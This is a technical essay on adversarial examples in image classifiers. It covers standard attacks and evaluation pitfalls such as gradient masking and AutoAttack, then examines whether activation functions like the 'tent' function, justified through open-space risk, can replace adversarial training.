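# Activation functions, normalisation and adversarial robustness: can architecture replace adversarial training?

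## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-studied examples are images, where an attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly classified picture by amounts too small to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise reduces accuracy far less than deliberate changes do. On handwritten digits, networks still classified about half of the images correctly when noise made the digits hard to read, while deliberate changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the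 altered images.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which researchers attack the network throughout training and train it on the altered images. This multiplies the computation required, so researchers have repeatedly proposed changing the network instead, especially its activation functions and normalisation layers. The main difficulty in judging these proposals is measuring robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon found the evaluations of most proposed defences to be wrong or incomplete.

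### Layers, pre-activations and activation functions

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write a single neuron as σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b to get the pre-activation, and passes this sum through a fixed non-linear activation function σ. The most common choice in image classifiers has long been ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive pre-activations and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, and a deep network feeds the outputs of each layer into the next. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

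Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient with respect to the pixels can be obtained in the same way with almost no extra computation, and most attacks start from this gradient.

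A toy network with two pixels will make the attacks concrete. Its hidden layer has two neurons, with pre-activations 4x₁ and x₂, both followed by ReLU. Its output is

g = ReLU(4x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂) − 2,

which stands for the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog". For the image (0.3, 0.6) the pre-activations are 1.2 and 0.6, so g = 1.2 + 1.8 − 2 = 1, and the answer is "cat".

### Perturbation budgets

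A perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the summed squares), so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. The usual l∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST budget can be larger because the pixels are nearly all black or white.

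Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Finding the worst change within the budget is usually intractable, so every attack is an approximation, and the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. Because a failed attack does not by itself prove that the network is robust, Carlini and colleagues want the attacker to know everything about the defence, including the weights. This is called the white-box setting, as opposed to the black-box setting, where the attacker can at most query the network. They also concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a network which fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

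### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to linearity. If a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, an attacker can shift the sum by ε·m·n by raising each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with weights of average size 0.1, an ε of 8/255 shifts the sum by about 9.6. ReLU networks are built from linear pieces because these are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a tension between making models easy to train and making them non-linear enough to resist attack, and much of the later work on activation functions aims to resolve this tension.

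Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the same trick to a whole network:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where L is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. The attacker runs the network once forwards and once backwards, keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. In the toy network g rises with both pixels, so FGSM lowers both. A budget of 0.1 gives (0.2, 0.5) and g = 0.3, still "cat". A budget of 0.15 gives (0.15, 0.45) and g = −0.05, which is "dog". On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a standard-trained network err on 89.4% of the test images.

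One step is enough when the network is linear between the old image and the new one. Where it bends, the gradient at the starting point misleads, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does better by taking many small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and take a step of size α. For l∞ the step follows the sign of the gradient; for l2 it follows the gradient rescaled to length one.
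3. Project back: if the point has left the budget or the valid pixel range, move it to the nearest allowed point. For l∞ this means clipping each pixel.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, and if time allows restart from another random point.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate without an attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up well for their own networks but has often failed for other people's.

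### Minimum-norm attacks

FGSM and PGD look for a perturbation that changes the label within a fixed size limit, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that does so. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds a minimum-norm attack from the linear case. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest step to the boundary is exactly r = −f(x)·w/‖w‖². For the toy network this gives −(1/25)·(4, 3) = (−0.16, −0.12), a change of l2 length 0.2 that lands exactly on the boundary. A real network is not linear, so DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary.

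The attack by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is slower and stronger. In its l2 form it minimises

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ),

where δ is the change and f is the amount by which the best rival logit still exceeds the logit of the class the attacker wants. A small c keeps the change small but may never flip the label; a large c flips it wastefully. Carlini and Wagner search for a good c by repeated halving, and in their comparison of loss functions they allowed 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps each.

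A competent attack with no limit on how much it can change an image succeeds on practically every image, so its success rate is informative about robustness only when the size of the changes is also reported. Carlini and Wagner reached 100% success on both ordinary networks and supposedly hardened ones. Any network, fragile or robust, should therefore show 0% accuracy "under Carlini-Wagner". An accuracy of 60% would mean that the attack failed on six images in ten because it used too few steps or had useless gradients.

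Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure robustness by the average size of the smallest change that fools a network, relative to the length of the image. They report 0.023 for one CIFAR-10 network and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a network for the large photograph collection ImageNet. When they estimated the distance with FGSM, a weaker attack, the same CIFAR-10 network scored 0.12, which made it look about five times as robust. Robust accuracy can be calculated from these distances as the share of test images that are correctly classified and whose smallest successful change exceeds ε.

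### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it runs on the attacked images. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies this procedure when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network, because ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in training all the same.

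Adversarial training takes more computation than standard training because each PGD step in the inner problem needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The usual CIFAR-10 recipe takes 7 steps of size 2 with a perturbation budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Each batch therefore needs eight forward-backward passes instead of one, which is roughly eight times the computation. The MNIST recipe takes 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, which requires about forty-one times the computation of standard training.

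Adversarial training has other drawbacks. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, so they made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% with standard training to 87.3% with adversarial training.

Using FGSM as the inner attack would take much less computation, because it needs only one extra pass. Goodfellow and colleagues trained that way on MNIST and cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets a network can learn the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes and remain vulnerable to PGD. For the same reason, robust accuracy measured only with FGSM is very weak evidence of robustness.

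### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, or the smallest K for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. In the l2 norm, the toy network's first layer magnifies a change by at most 4, ReLU by at most 1, and the second layer by at most √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16. The product, about 12.6, is an upper bound on the network's constant. The true constant is √(4² + 3²) = 5, because the pixel that the first layer magnifies most is not the one that the second layer weights most. Dividing the margin g by the constant gives a radius within which no adversarial example can exist, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, using the constant of the region around the image. Here the radius is 1/5 = 0.2, the same distance that DeepFool found, while the layer-by-layer bound guarantees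 only 0.08. Szegedy and colleagues had already pointed out that large layer bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small ones rule them out. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that classifiers with strong guarantees of this kind exist, but that simple ways of computing the constant also have limits. Networks with smaller constants are commonly expected to be more robust, an expectation repeated in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), but this requires the margin to stay fixed. Halving every output of the toy network halves both its constant and its margin, so the radius stays at 0.2.

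### Gradient masking

Suppose someone rounds the output of the toy network to two decimal places. The output becomes a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged and PGD stays at its random starting point, so a tester who relied on them could report that the network is very robust. Yet the network still classifies the image (0.15, 0.45) as "dog". This is gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail because the gradients vanish or are misleading, even though adversarial examples exist.

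*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) uses the term "gradient masking" for unintentional cases too. Activation functions can cause it if they go flat for large inputs, which makes gradients vanish, or if they contain jumps, which make gradients wrong. The final softmax can also mask gradients when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Defensive distillation, an early defence, exploited this effect and cut the success rate of the attacks of its day from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later attacked the logits directly and succeeded every time.

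Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference that year. Seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly, for instance by leaving the network unchanged in the forward pass and replacing the layer that masked the gradients with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

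The signs of masking are all results that ought to be impossible, or nearly so, when attacks work as they should:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. PGD can do whatever FGSM does and more, so if FGSM causes more errors, PGD has got stuck.
- Transfer attacks, which reuse adversarial examples made on a different network, beat white-box attacks. So do attacks that only query the network. The white-box attacker knows strictly more and should win.
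- Attacks without a limit on size fail to bring accuracy to 0%. An attacker who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label from that.
- More steps or more restarts keep lowering accuracy, which means that the tester stopped before the attack had finished.

Athalye and colleagues add two more signs of gradient masking. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and attacks succeed no more often when the perturbation budget is much larger.

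Mądry and colleagues' networks gave healthy results. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 64.2% accuracy against 7-step PGD examples made on an independently trained copy, and 50.0% against examples made on the network itself. This is the expected order, because attacking the network directly should lower accuracy more. The fourth sign needs more judgement, because some decline is normal as an attack gets more steps and starts. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when they went from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts. The decline is worrying if accuracy is still falling steeply where the evaluation ends.

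A network that shows none of these signs may still be less robust than it appears, because, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out, nobody may have found the right attack yet. The checks themselves are also disputed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) records an exchange in which critics broke a defence called Sabre by correcting one line of its code, and its designers replied that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. The designers overlooked why testers run such attacks, which is to find out whether the gradient attacks were working.

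### AutoAttack

Tuning an attack for every new defence takes skill, and the designers of a defence have little incentive to do it well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

The first, APGD-CE, is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far, which removes the risk of a badly chosen step size. The second, targeted APGD-DLR, uses the same procedure with the difference of logits ratio as its loss. This loss divides the gap between the logits of the correct class and a target class by another gap between logits, so multiplying all logits by a constant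 no longer makes the gradient vanish. The attack targets nine incorrect classes in turn. The third, targeted FAB, is a minimum-norm attack and approaches the decision boundary differently. The last, Square, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the input, keeps the ones that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein's measurements show why one attack is not enough to measure robustness. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for Mądry and colleagues' two networks and for the 2020 CIFAR-10 defences of Pang and colleagues and of Chan and colleagues. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

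| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

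Pang and colleagues' network looks almost invulnerable to PGD with the usual loss but has no robustness. The gradient-free attack did slightly better than the white-box attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Strictly speaking, this is a sign of gradient masking even in an adversarially trained network, though the difference here is only about two percentage points.

Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than originally published for all but one of 49 networks without random components, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue that no automated attack can replace one designed against the particular defence.

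### What it could mean for architecture to substitute

People who say that architecture can replace adversarial training may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The boldest claim is that standard training alone will produce a robust network, given the right activation function or normalisation. This would avoid all the extra computation of adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early reason for doubt. A large enough network can represent a function that resists attack, but standard training does not require it to learn one, so robustness would have to be a by-product of the design. Gradient masking can most easily make this claim look true, so testing it requires the strongest attacks. The 44% robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is a first point of comparison.

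Another claim is that architecture can yield proofs of robustness without generating adversarial examples. If the design keeps the Lipschitz constant small, dividing each image's margin by the constant certifies that image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified at the given budget. Masking cannot inflate it, because it involves no attack. But certified accuracy is a lower bound on what the network withstands, while robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so comparing the two disadvantages the certified network. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged provable defences not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. On MNIST, however, the network that best withstood their attacks was one trained for provable guarantees, with a verified accuracy of 93.32%.

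The most modest claim is that a better component adds robustness on top of adversarial training. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists activation functions and batch normalisation among the components that strongly influence the results of adversarial training. A better component does not replace adversarial training here, because the attack still runs on every batch, but a large enough gain might let a network reach the same robustness with fewer steps or fewer parameters. A fair test changes only the component. The change can also reduce robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples on the modified network.

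## Open-space risk as an explanation of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, attributed them more specifically to activation functions such as ReLU, which keep responding however far a pre-activation moves beyond its range in training. If attackers depend on this, an activation function that falls back to zero should make a network robust under standard training. Rozsa and Boult designed such a function, the tent. They took the concept of open-space risk from open set recognition, which deals with unfamiliar inputs, whereas adversarial examples are familiar inputs with small changes.

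### Open set recognition

An ordinary image classifier gives every input one of the labels it was trained on. In open set recognition, some inputs belong to classes that were absent from training, so the classifier must also be able to answer "unknown". *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) first defined the problem formally. In its example, a linear classifier learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds with a single plane, and labels everything on one side "dog". That side extends to infinity, so a raccoon may well fall on it, as may something that resembles no animal.

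Open-space risk measures this danger. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let O be open space, the region far from the known data, and let S be a large ball that contains the positive training examples as well as the open space labelled positive. Then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Open-space risk is the share of the recognised region that lies far from the data, so it cannot exceed 1. Suppose the data fill a ball, the plane passes through its centre, and S is ten times as wide. In two dimensions, the risk for the half-space is then 1 − (1/10)² = 0.99.

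A classifier could make its open-space risk R_O(f) tiny by recognising almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the open set risk, R_O(f) + λ·R_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ is its weight. Their 1-vs-set machine adds a second plane parallel to a linear classifier's decision plane and recognises only what falls between the two. They trained it on about 5% of the classes in an 88-class test and drew the negative test images from a different collection. It beat other linear classifiers by a statistically significant margin in all but one comparison.

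Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, extended the idea to non-linear classifiers with compact abating probability models. In such a model the probability of belonging to a class falls as a point moves away from the known data into open space. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, give a concrete case. The probability that a new point x′ belongs with a training point xᵢ is

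exp(−(‖xᵢ − x′‖ / s)^k),

where they fit s and k to half the distances between xᵢ and the nearest points of other classes. With s = 1 and k = 2, the probability is 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. If the classifier answers "unknown" below 0.05, xᵢ accounts for a ball of radius 1.73 and nothing outside it. The ball is finite because the probability depends on distance in every direction.

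### Neurons as weak classifiers

Rozsa and Boult apply this to the inside of a network. A neuron might respond to smooth curved strokes, for example, with a positive output when it detects them and zero otherwise. They regard each such neuron as a weak classifier and the network as a large collection of them. A neuron with ReLU then has the same defect as the dog classifier, since it recognises every pre-activation above zero. An attacker can follow the gradient, push the pre-activation far beyond its training range, and get an ever larger response. The tent removes this option. It is

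f(z) = max(0, δ − |z|),

where the half-width δ is learned in training. The response peaks at δ when z = 0, falls off on both sides, and is zero beyond ±δ.

For the proofs, Rozsa and Boult define the known space as all points within a distance r of some training sample, and open space as the rest. They integrate the size of the response, whereas the 2013 definition used only a yes-or-no response. They take S to be the smallest ball that contains the known space.

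Their first theorem states that monotonic activation functions, including ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, have unbounded open-space risk. Let v be the largest pre-activation in training. The ratio's denominator is a fixed positive number, and its numerator contains the area under the activation function from v + r up to some point z. Beyond v + r the function is positive and never decreases, so this area is at least the function's value at v + r times the distance z − v − r, which grows without limit as z increases. This holds even for bounded functions such as tanh, which never exceeds 1 but has infinite area under it. The open set risk is also unbounded, because it adds a training error to the open-space risk.

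The second theorem states that tents limit open-space risk. Dividing a tent by δ² gives it an area of 1, so it can serve as a probability density. This density falls with distance from zero and vanishes beyond δ, which makes it a compact abating probability model centred on a training sample at zero. The 2014 paper had already proved that such models limit open-space risk, and scaling the tent back to its original height does not change where it is zero. The same bound follows more directly from the area under the original tent, which is δ², so the numerator can never exceed δ².

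Suppose the training pre-activations of a neuron fill the interval from −2 to 2, and r = 0.5. The known space is then the interval from −2.5 to 2.5, over which ReLU has an area of 2.5²/2 = 3.125. If open space is cut off at 10, ReLU's area there is (10² − 2.5²)/2 = 46.875, and the ratio of open-space to known-space area is 15. If it is cut off at 100, the ratio is about 1,600. For tanh, the ratios are about 4 and 54. A tent with δ = 1 has a ratio of 0 at any cut-off because its output is 0 everywhere outside the known space. But if the training pre-activations filled only the interval from −0.3 to 0.3, with r = 0.1, the same tent would have an area of 0.36 in open space and 0.64 in known space, a ratio of 0.56.

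The contrast between finite and infinite risk depends on the new denominator. Under the 2013 definition, S also contains the open space, so no activation function can have unbounded risk. ReLU's risk of 15 becomes 15/16, or 0.94, and its risk of 1,600 becomes 0.999. Nearly all of ReLU's possible response still lies outside the range of the training data, but this is a weaker claim than infinite risk. Rozsa and Boult concede that the risk is bounded in practice, since real networks have finite weights and inputs. They argue that the largest value a monotonic function could reach is still large, whereas the half-widths their networks learned were usually below 1.

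### Whether adversarial examples lie in open space

The theorems are about inputs far from the training data, but adversarial examples are close to ordinary images by construction. A new CIFAR-10 photograph usually differs from every training photograph by much more than the attacker's 8/255 in some pixels. So if r is small enough to put adversarial examples in open space, ordinary test images are in open space too, and the network classifies most of them correctly.

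Rozsa and Boult anticipate this objection and answer that an adversarial example is in open space relative to the label it receives. For example, an image of a cat that the network calls a dog lies far from the training images of dogs. This definition of open space seems too permissive to me, since it covers nearly every misclassified image, including mistakes on unaltered photographs.

In the 2013 framework, confusing two known classes counts towards the training error R_E, which is separate from open-space risk. The reply also concerns the label the whole network gives, while the theorems concern the pre-activation of a single neuron.

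A better defence of the hypothesis is that a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in a pre-activation. The shift of almost 10 in the linear argument would take most neurons out of their training range. Rozsa and Boult looked for such shifts in three MNIST networks by comparing pre-activations on 10,000 clean test images with those on the same images after a PGD attack. In a standard-trained ReLU network, which classified only 39 of the attacked images correctly, the attack clearly widened the range of pre-activations in the top two layers. In a network with tent activations, the ranges stayed fairly stable except at the top layer.

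The third network, which had ReLUs and adversarial training, weakens the case for this explanation. It kept 91.46% accuracy under the attack and its pre-activations stayed within their usual range, even though its neurons have unbounded open-space risk by the first theorem. Unbounded risk is therefore not enough to make a network fragile. The wider range of pre-activations in the first network may also be a by-product of the attack, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. A minimum-norm attack, which stops near the decision boundary, would be a better test of whether attackers need open space.

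Adversarial examples do not require open space in the toy network of the previous section. The shortest route from the image (0.3, 0.6) to the decision boundary lowers the pre-activations from 1.2 and 0.6 to 0.56 and 0.48. If values between 0 and 2 were common in training, this attack stays within the known space of both neurons.

### The slope of the tent and the shape of its response

The tent has a slope of +1 on its left side and −1 on its right, and ReLU has a slope of +1 wherever it is active. A small change in the pre-activation therefore changes an active neuron's output by the same magnitude with either function. Both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so replacing one with the other does not improve a layer-by-layer robustness bound.

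If we replace both ReLUs in the toy network with tents of half-width 2, and change the final constant from −2 to −4 so that the image (0.3, 0.6) still scores g = 1, the gradient changes from (4, 3) to (−4, −3). Its length is still 5, and the decision boundary is still 0.2 away. The attacker now has to brighten the pixels instead of darkening them, and reaches the boundary at (0.46, 0.72).

A tent's output can never change by more than δ, while a ReLU's output can grow as far as the attacker can push it. This limit could help when many small pixel changes add up to a large shift in one neuron's input. But a narrow tent is easy to switch off, because shifting its input by δ in either direction takes its output from its peak to zero. Whether the benefit outweighs this weakness depends on the weights that training produces, so it can't be determined from the open-space argument alone.

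The second theorem has a further limitation when the input has two or more dimensions. A tent neuron responds wherever its pre-activation w·x + b lies between −δ and δ. This region is a slab of width 2δ/‖w‖ between two parallel planes, and it extends infinitely in the directions along them. For example, if the pre-activation is 4x₁ and δ = 1, the neuron responds whenever x₁ is between −0.25 and 0.25, even if x₂ is a million.

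The tent's open-space risk, like ReLU's, is unbounded when measured in the input space. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, its pre-activation is x₁, and the known space is a disc of radius 2.5. If open space ends at ±10 in both directions, the ratio of total activation in open space to total activation in the known space is about 3 for a tent of half-width 1 and 95 for ReLU. At ±100, the ratios are about 40 and 96,000. The tent's ratio is much lower, but both grow without limit as open space expands. The theorem that bounds the tent's risk holds only along the neuron's own pre-activation.

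The 1-vs-set machine recognises this same slab. Scheirer and colleagues described its open-space risk as zero because a slab takes up a vanishing share of a ball as the ball grows. However, their own ratio compares the slab with the whole recognised region, not with the ball. By that measure, a thin slab through the centre of the data scores about 0.9 in two dimensions when the outer ball is ten times as wide as the data, against 0.99 for the half-space. They then used a finer measure that penalises thick slabs. The models of Rudd and colleagues avoid the problem because they fall off in every direction.

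### Confidence far from the data

Open-space risk is a much better description of a different failure, in which networks give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this failure is inherent to ReLU networks. They call adversarial examples "a related but different problem".

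Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is scaled by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. There, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. If no two classes have identical weights in that region, then for almost every x one logit has a higher rate than all the others, and its softmax probability tends to 1. In the toy network, scaling (0.3, 0.6) by α gives g = 3α − 2, so the probability of "cat" is 73% at α = 1, 98% at α = 2 and 99.995% at α = 4.

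This proof does not work for tent activations. In almost every direction, a large enough α takes the input out of every slab in the first layer. All the tents in that layer then output zero, so the logits stop changing and every class has the same weights, all zero. But the constant prediction can still be confident. The toy network with tents gives g = −4 for all α ≥ 4, which means "dog" with 98% probability.

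Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which add up bumps of the form exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²) centred on the training points xₗ. They proved that such a network gives each of K classes a probability within ε of 1/K wherever the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least

(1/γ)·log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the bump weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% at any distance above 2.64. This is the behaviour that open set recognition asks for, and Hein and colleagues considered it an important open problem to achieve it in a class of neural networks.

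Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem about ReLU networks does not apply to them directly, but networks are still overconfident on unfamiliar images. A standard-trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence (the probability of its top class) of 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise. Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence with a method related to adversarial training. They filled half of each batch with noise images, used PGD to find nearby noise on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on that noise. Confidence fell to 10% on noise, which is chance level for ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers. Confidence did not fall on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like those of CIFAR-10.

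The same experiment indicates how much reducing overconfidence far from the training data helps with adversarial examples. Average confidence on adversarial CIFAR-10 images, made with a large perturbation budget of 0.1, fell from 100% to 63%. Hein and colleagues also measured how often a clean image received higher confidence than an adversarial one, as a confidence-based detector would require. This rate rose from 3% to 51%, which is about chance level. It reached 78% on house numbers and 69% on MNIST, but only 27% on CIFAR-100. Reducing overconfidence far from the data thus had some effect near it, but the effect varied between datasets, and these figures concern detection, not robust accuracy.

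Robustness near the data does not guarantee good behaviour far from it. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) describes attacks that start from an image unrelated to any class and alter it until the network confidently assigns it to one. Networks trained adversarially or for provable robustness did much worse against these attacks than against ordinary ones.

### Defences that reject unfamiliar inputs

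If attackers depended on open space, a network that answered "unknown" there should stop them. Boult's laboratory had tested such a defence, OpenMax, two years before the tent activation function appeared. OpenMax replaces the softmax function at the end of a network. It stores the average logits of each class and assigns part of the probability to "unknown" when an input's logits are far from these averages. Its designers proved that it bounds open-space risk.

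Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked the ImageNet network GoogLeNet with softmax and with OpenMax. Their attack alters an image until its logits approach a chosen target. They tried to get each of eight photographs classified as every one of the 999 other classes. The first version used an extreme target, with a logit of 100 for the desired class and −100 for all others. It succeeded in at least 99% of attempts on each photograph with softmax, but in only 65% to 91% with OpenMax. The second version used the average logits of the desired class, which OpenMax stores, as the target. It succeeded against OpenMax in 97% to 100% of attempts, and the altered images looked almost identical to the originals.

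This result is hard to reconcile with the open-space hypothesis. Attacks using the extreme target move the logits far from all training data, where OpenMax can reject them. Attacks using the average target move them to the middle of another class's known space, with almost no loss of effectiveness. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020) likewise found that attacks easily fool OpenMax, and that adversarial training improved recognition of both known and unknown classes under attack.

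A simpler defence adds a "none of the above" class to the network's outputs and counts that answer as a successful rejection. This can make standard attacks look weaker than they are. An attack designed only to move an input out of its correct class may push it into the extra class and so fail, although another change of the same size would have produced a wrong known label. In *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026) examined how seven attacks on image classifiers and one on a language classifier fail against such defences, and adapted the attacks accordingly. With the adapted attacks, they showed that a "none of the above" class alone does not solve the problem of adversarial examples. They did not study tents, but a tent also cuts off the response to extreme values, so a fair test of it needs attacks that keep pre-activations within the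 range where the tents respond.

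## The tent activation function

The open-space argument does not settle whether tents make a network robust, so the case for them depends on experiments. Rozsa and Boult trained tent networks only on unattacked images and compared them with adversarially trained ReLU networks. The tent networks' average accuracy over six attacks was 15 percentage points higher on MNIST and 32 points higher on CIFAR-10. These averages are poor evidence that tents are robust enough to replace adversarial training, because the lead on MNIST comes entirely from one attack that has no perturbation budget, and the best tent networks on both datasets show signs of gradient masking.

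### Definition and derivatives

The network learns the half-width δ of the tent, f(z) = max(0, δ − |z|), along with its weights, so training needs two derivatives:

∂f/∂z = −sgn(z) if 0 < |z| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise;

∂f/∂δ = 1 if |z| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise.

The gradients with respect to the tent's input and its width are both zero outside the tent. If a neuron's pre-activation falls outside on every training image, its incoming weights get no gradient through it, and it contributes no gradient to the tent's width. ReLU neurons can become inactive in the same way, but only when their pre-activations are negative, whereas a tent outputs zero on both sides.

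Rozsa and Boult describe the tent as a ReLU joined to its mirror image. It is also an exact sum of three ReLUs:

f(z) = ReLU(z + δ) − 2·ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − δ).

A ReLU network with three times as many neurons per layer can therefore compute any function that a tent network computes, and it will have the same adversarial examples. If tents improve robustness, it must be because training with them leads to different functions, not because ReLU networks cannot represent robust ones.

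### The training recipe

If tents are too narrow for their inputs when training starts, most neurons fall outside the active range and the network cannot learn. Rozsa and Boult therefore put batch normalisation before every tent. It subtracts the batch mean from each pre-activation and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps most values near zero, where the tent is active.

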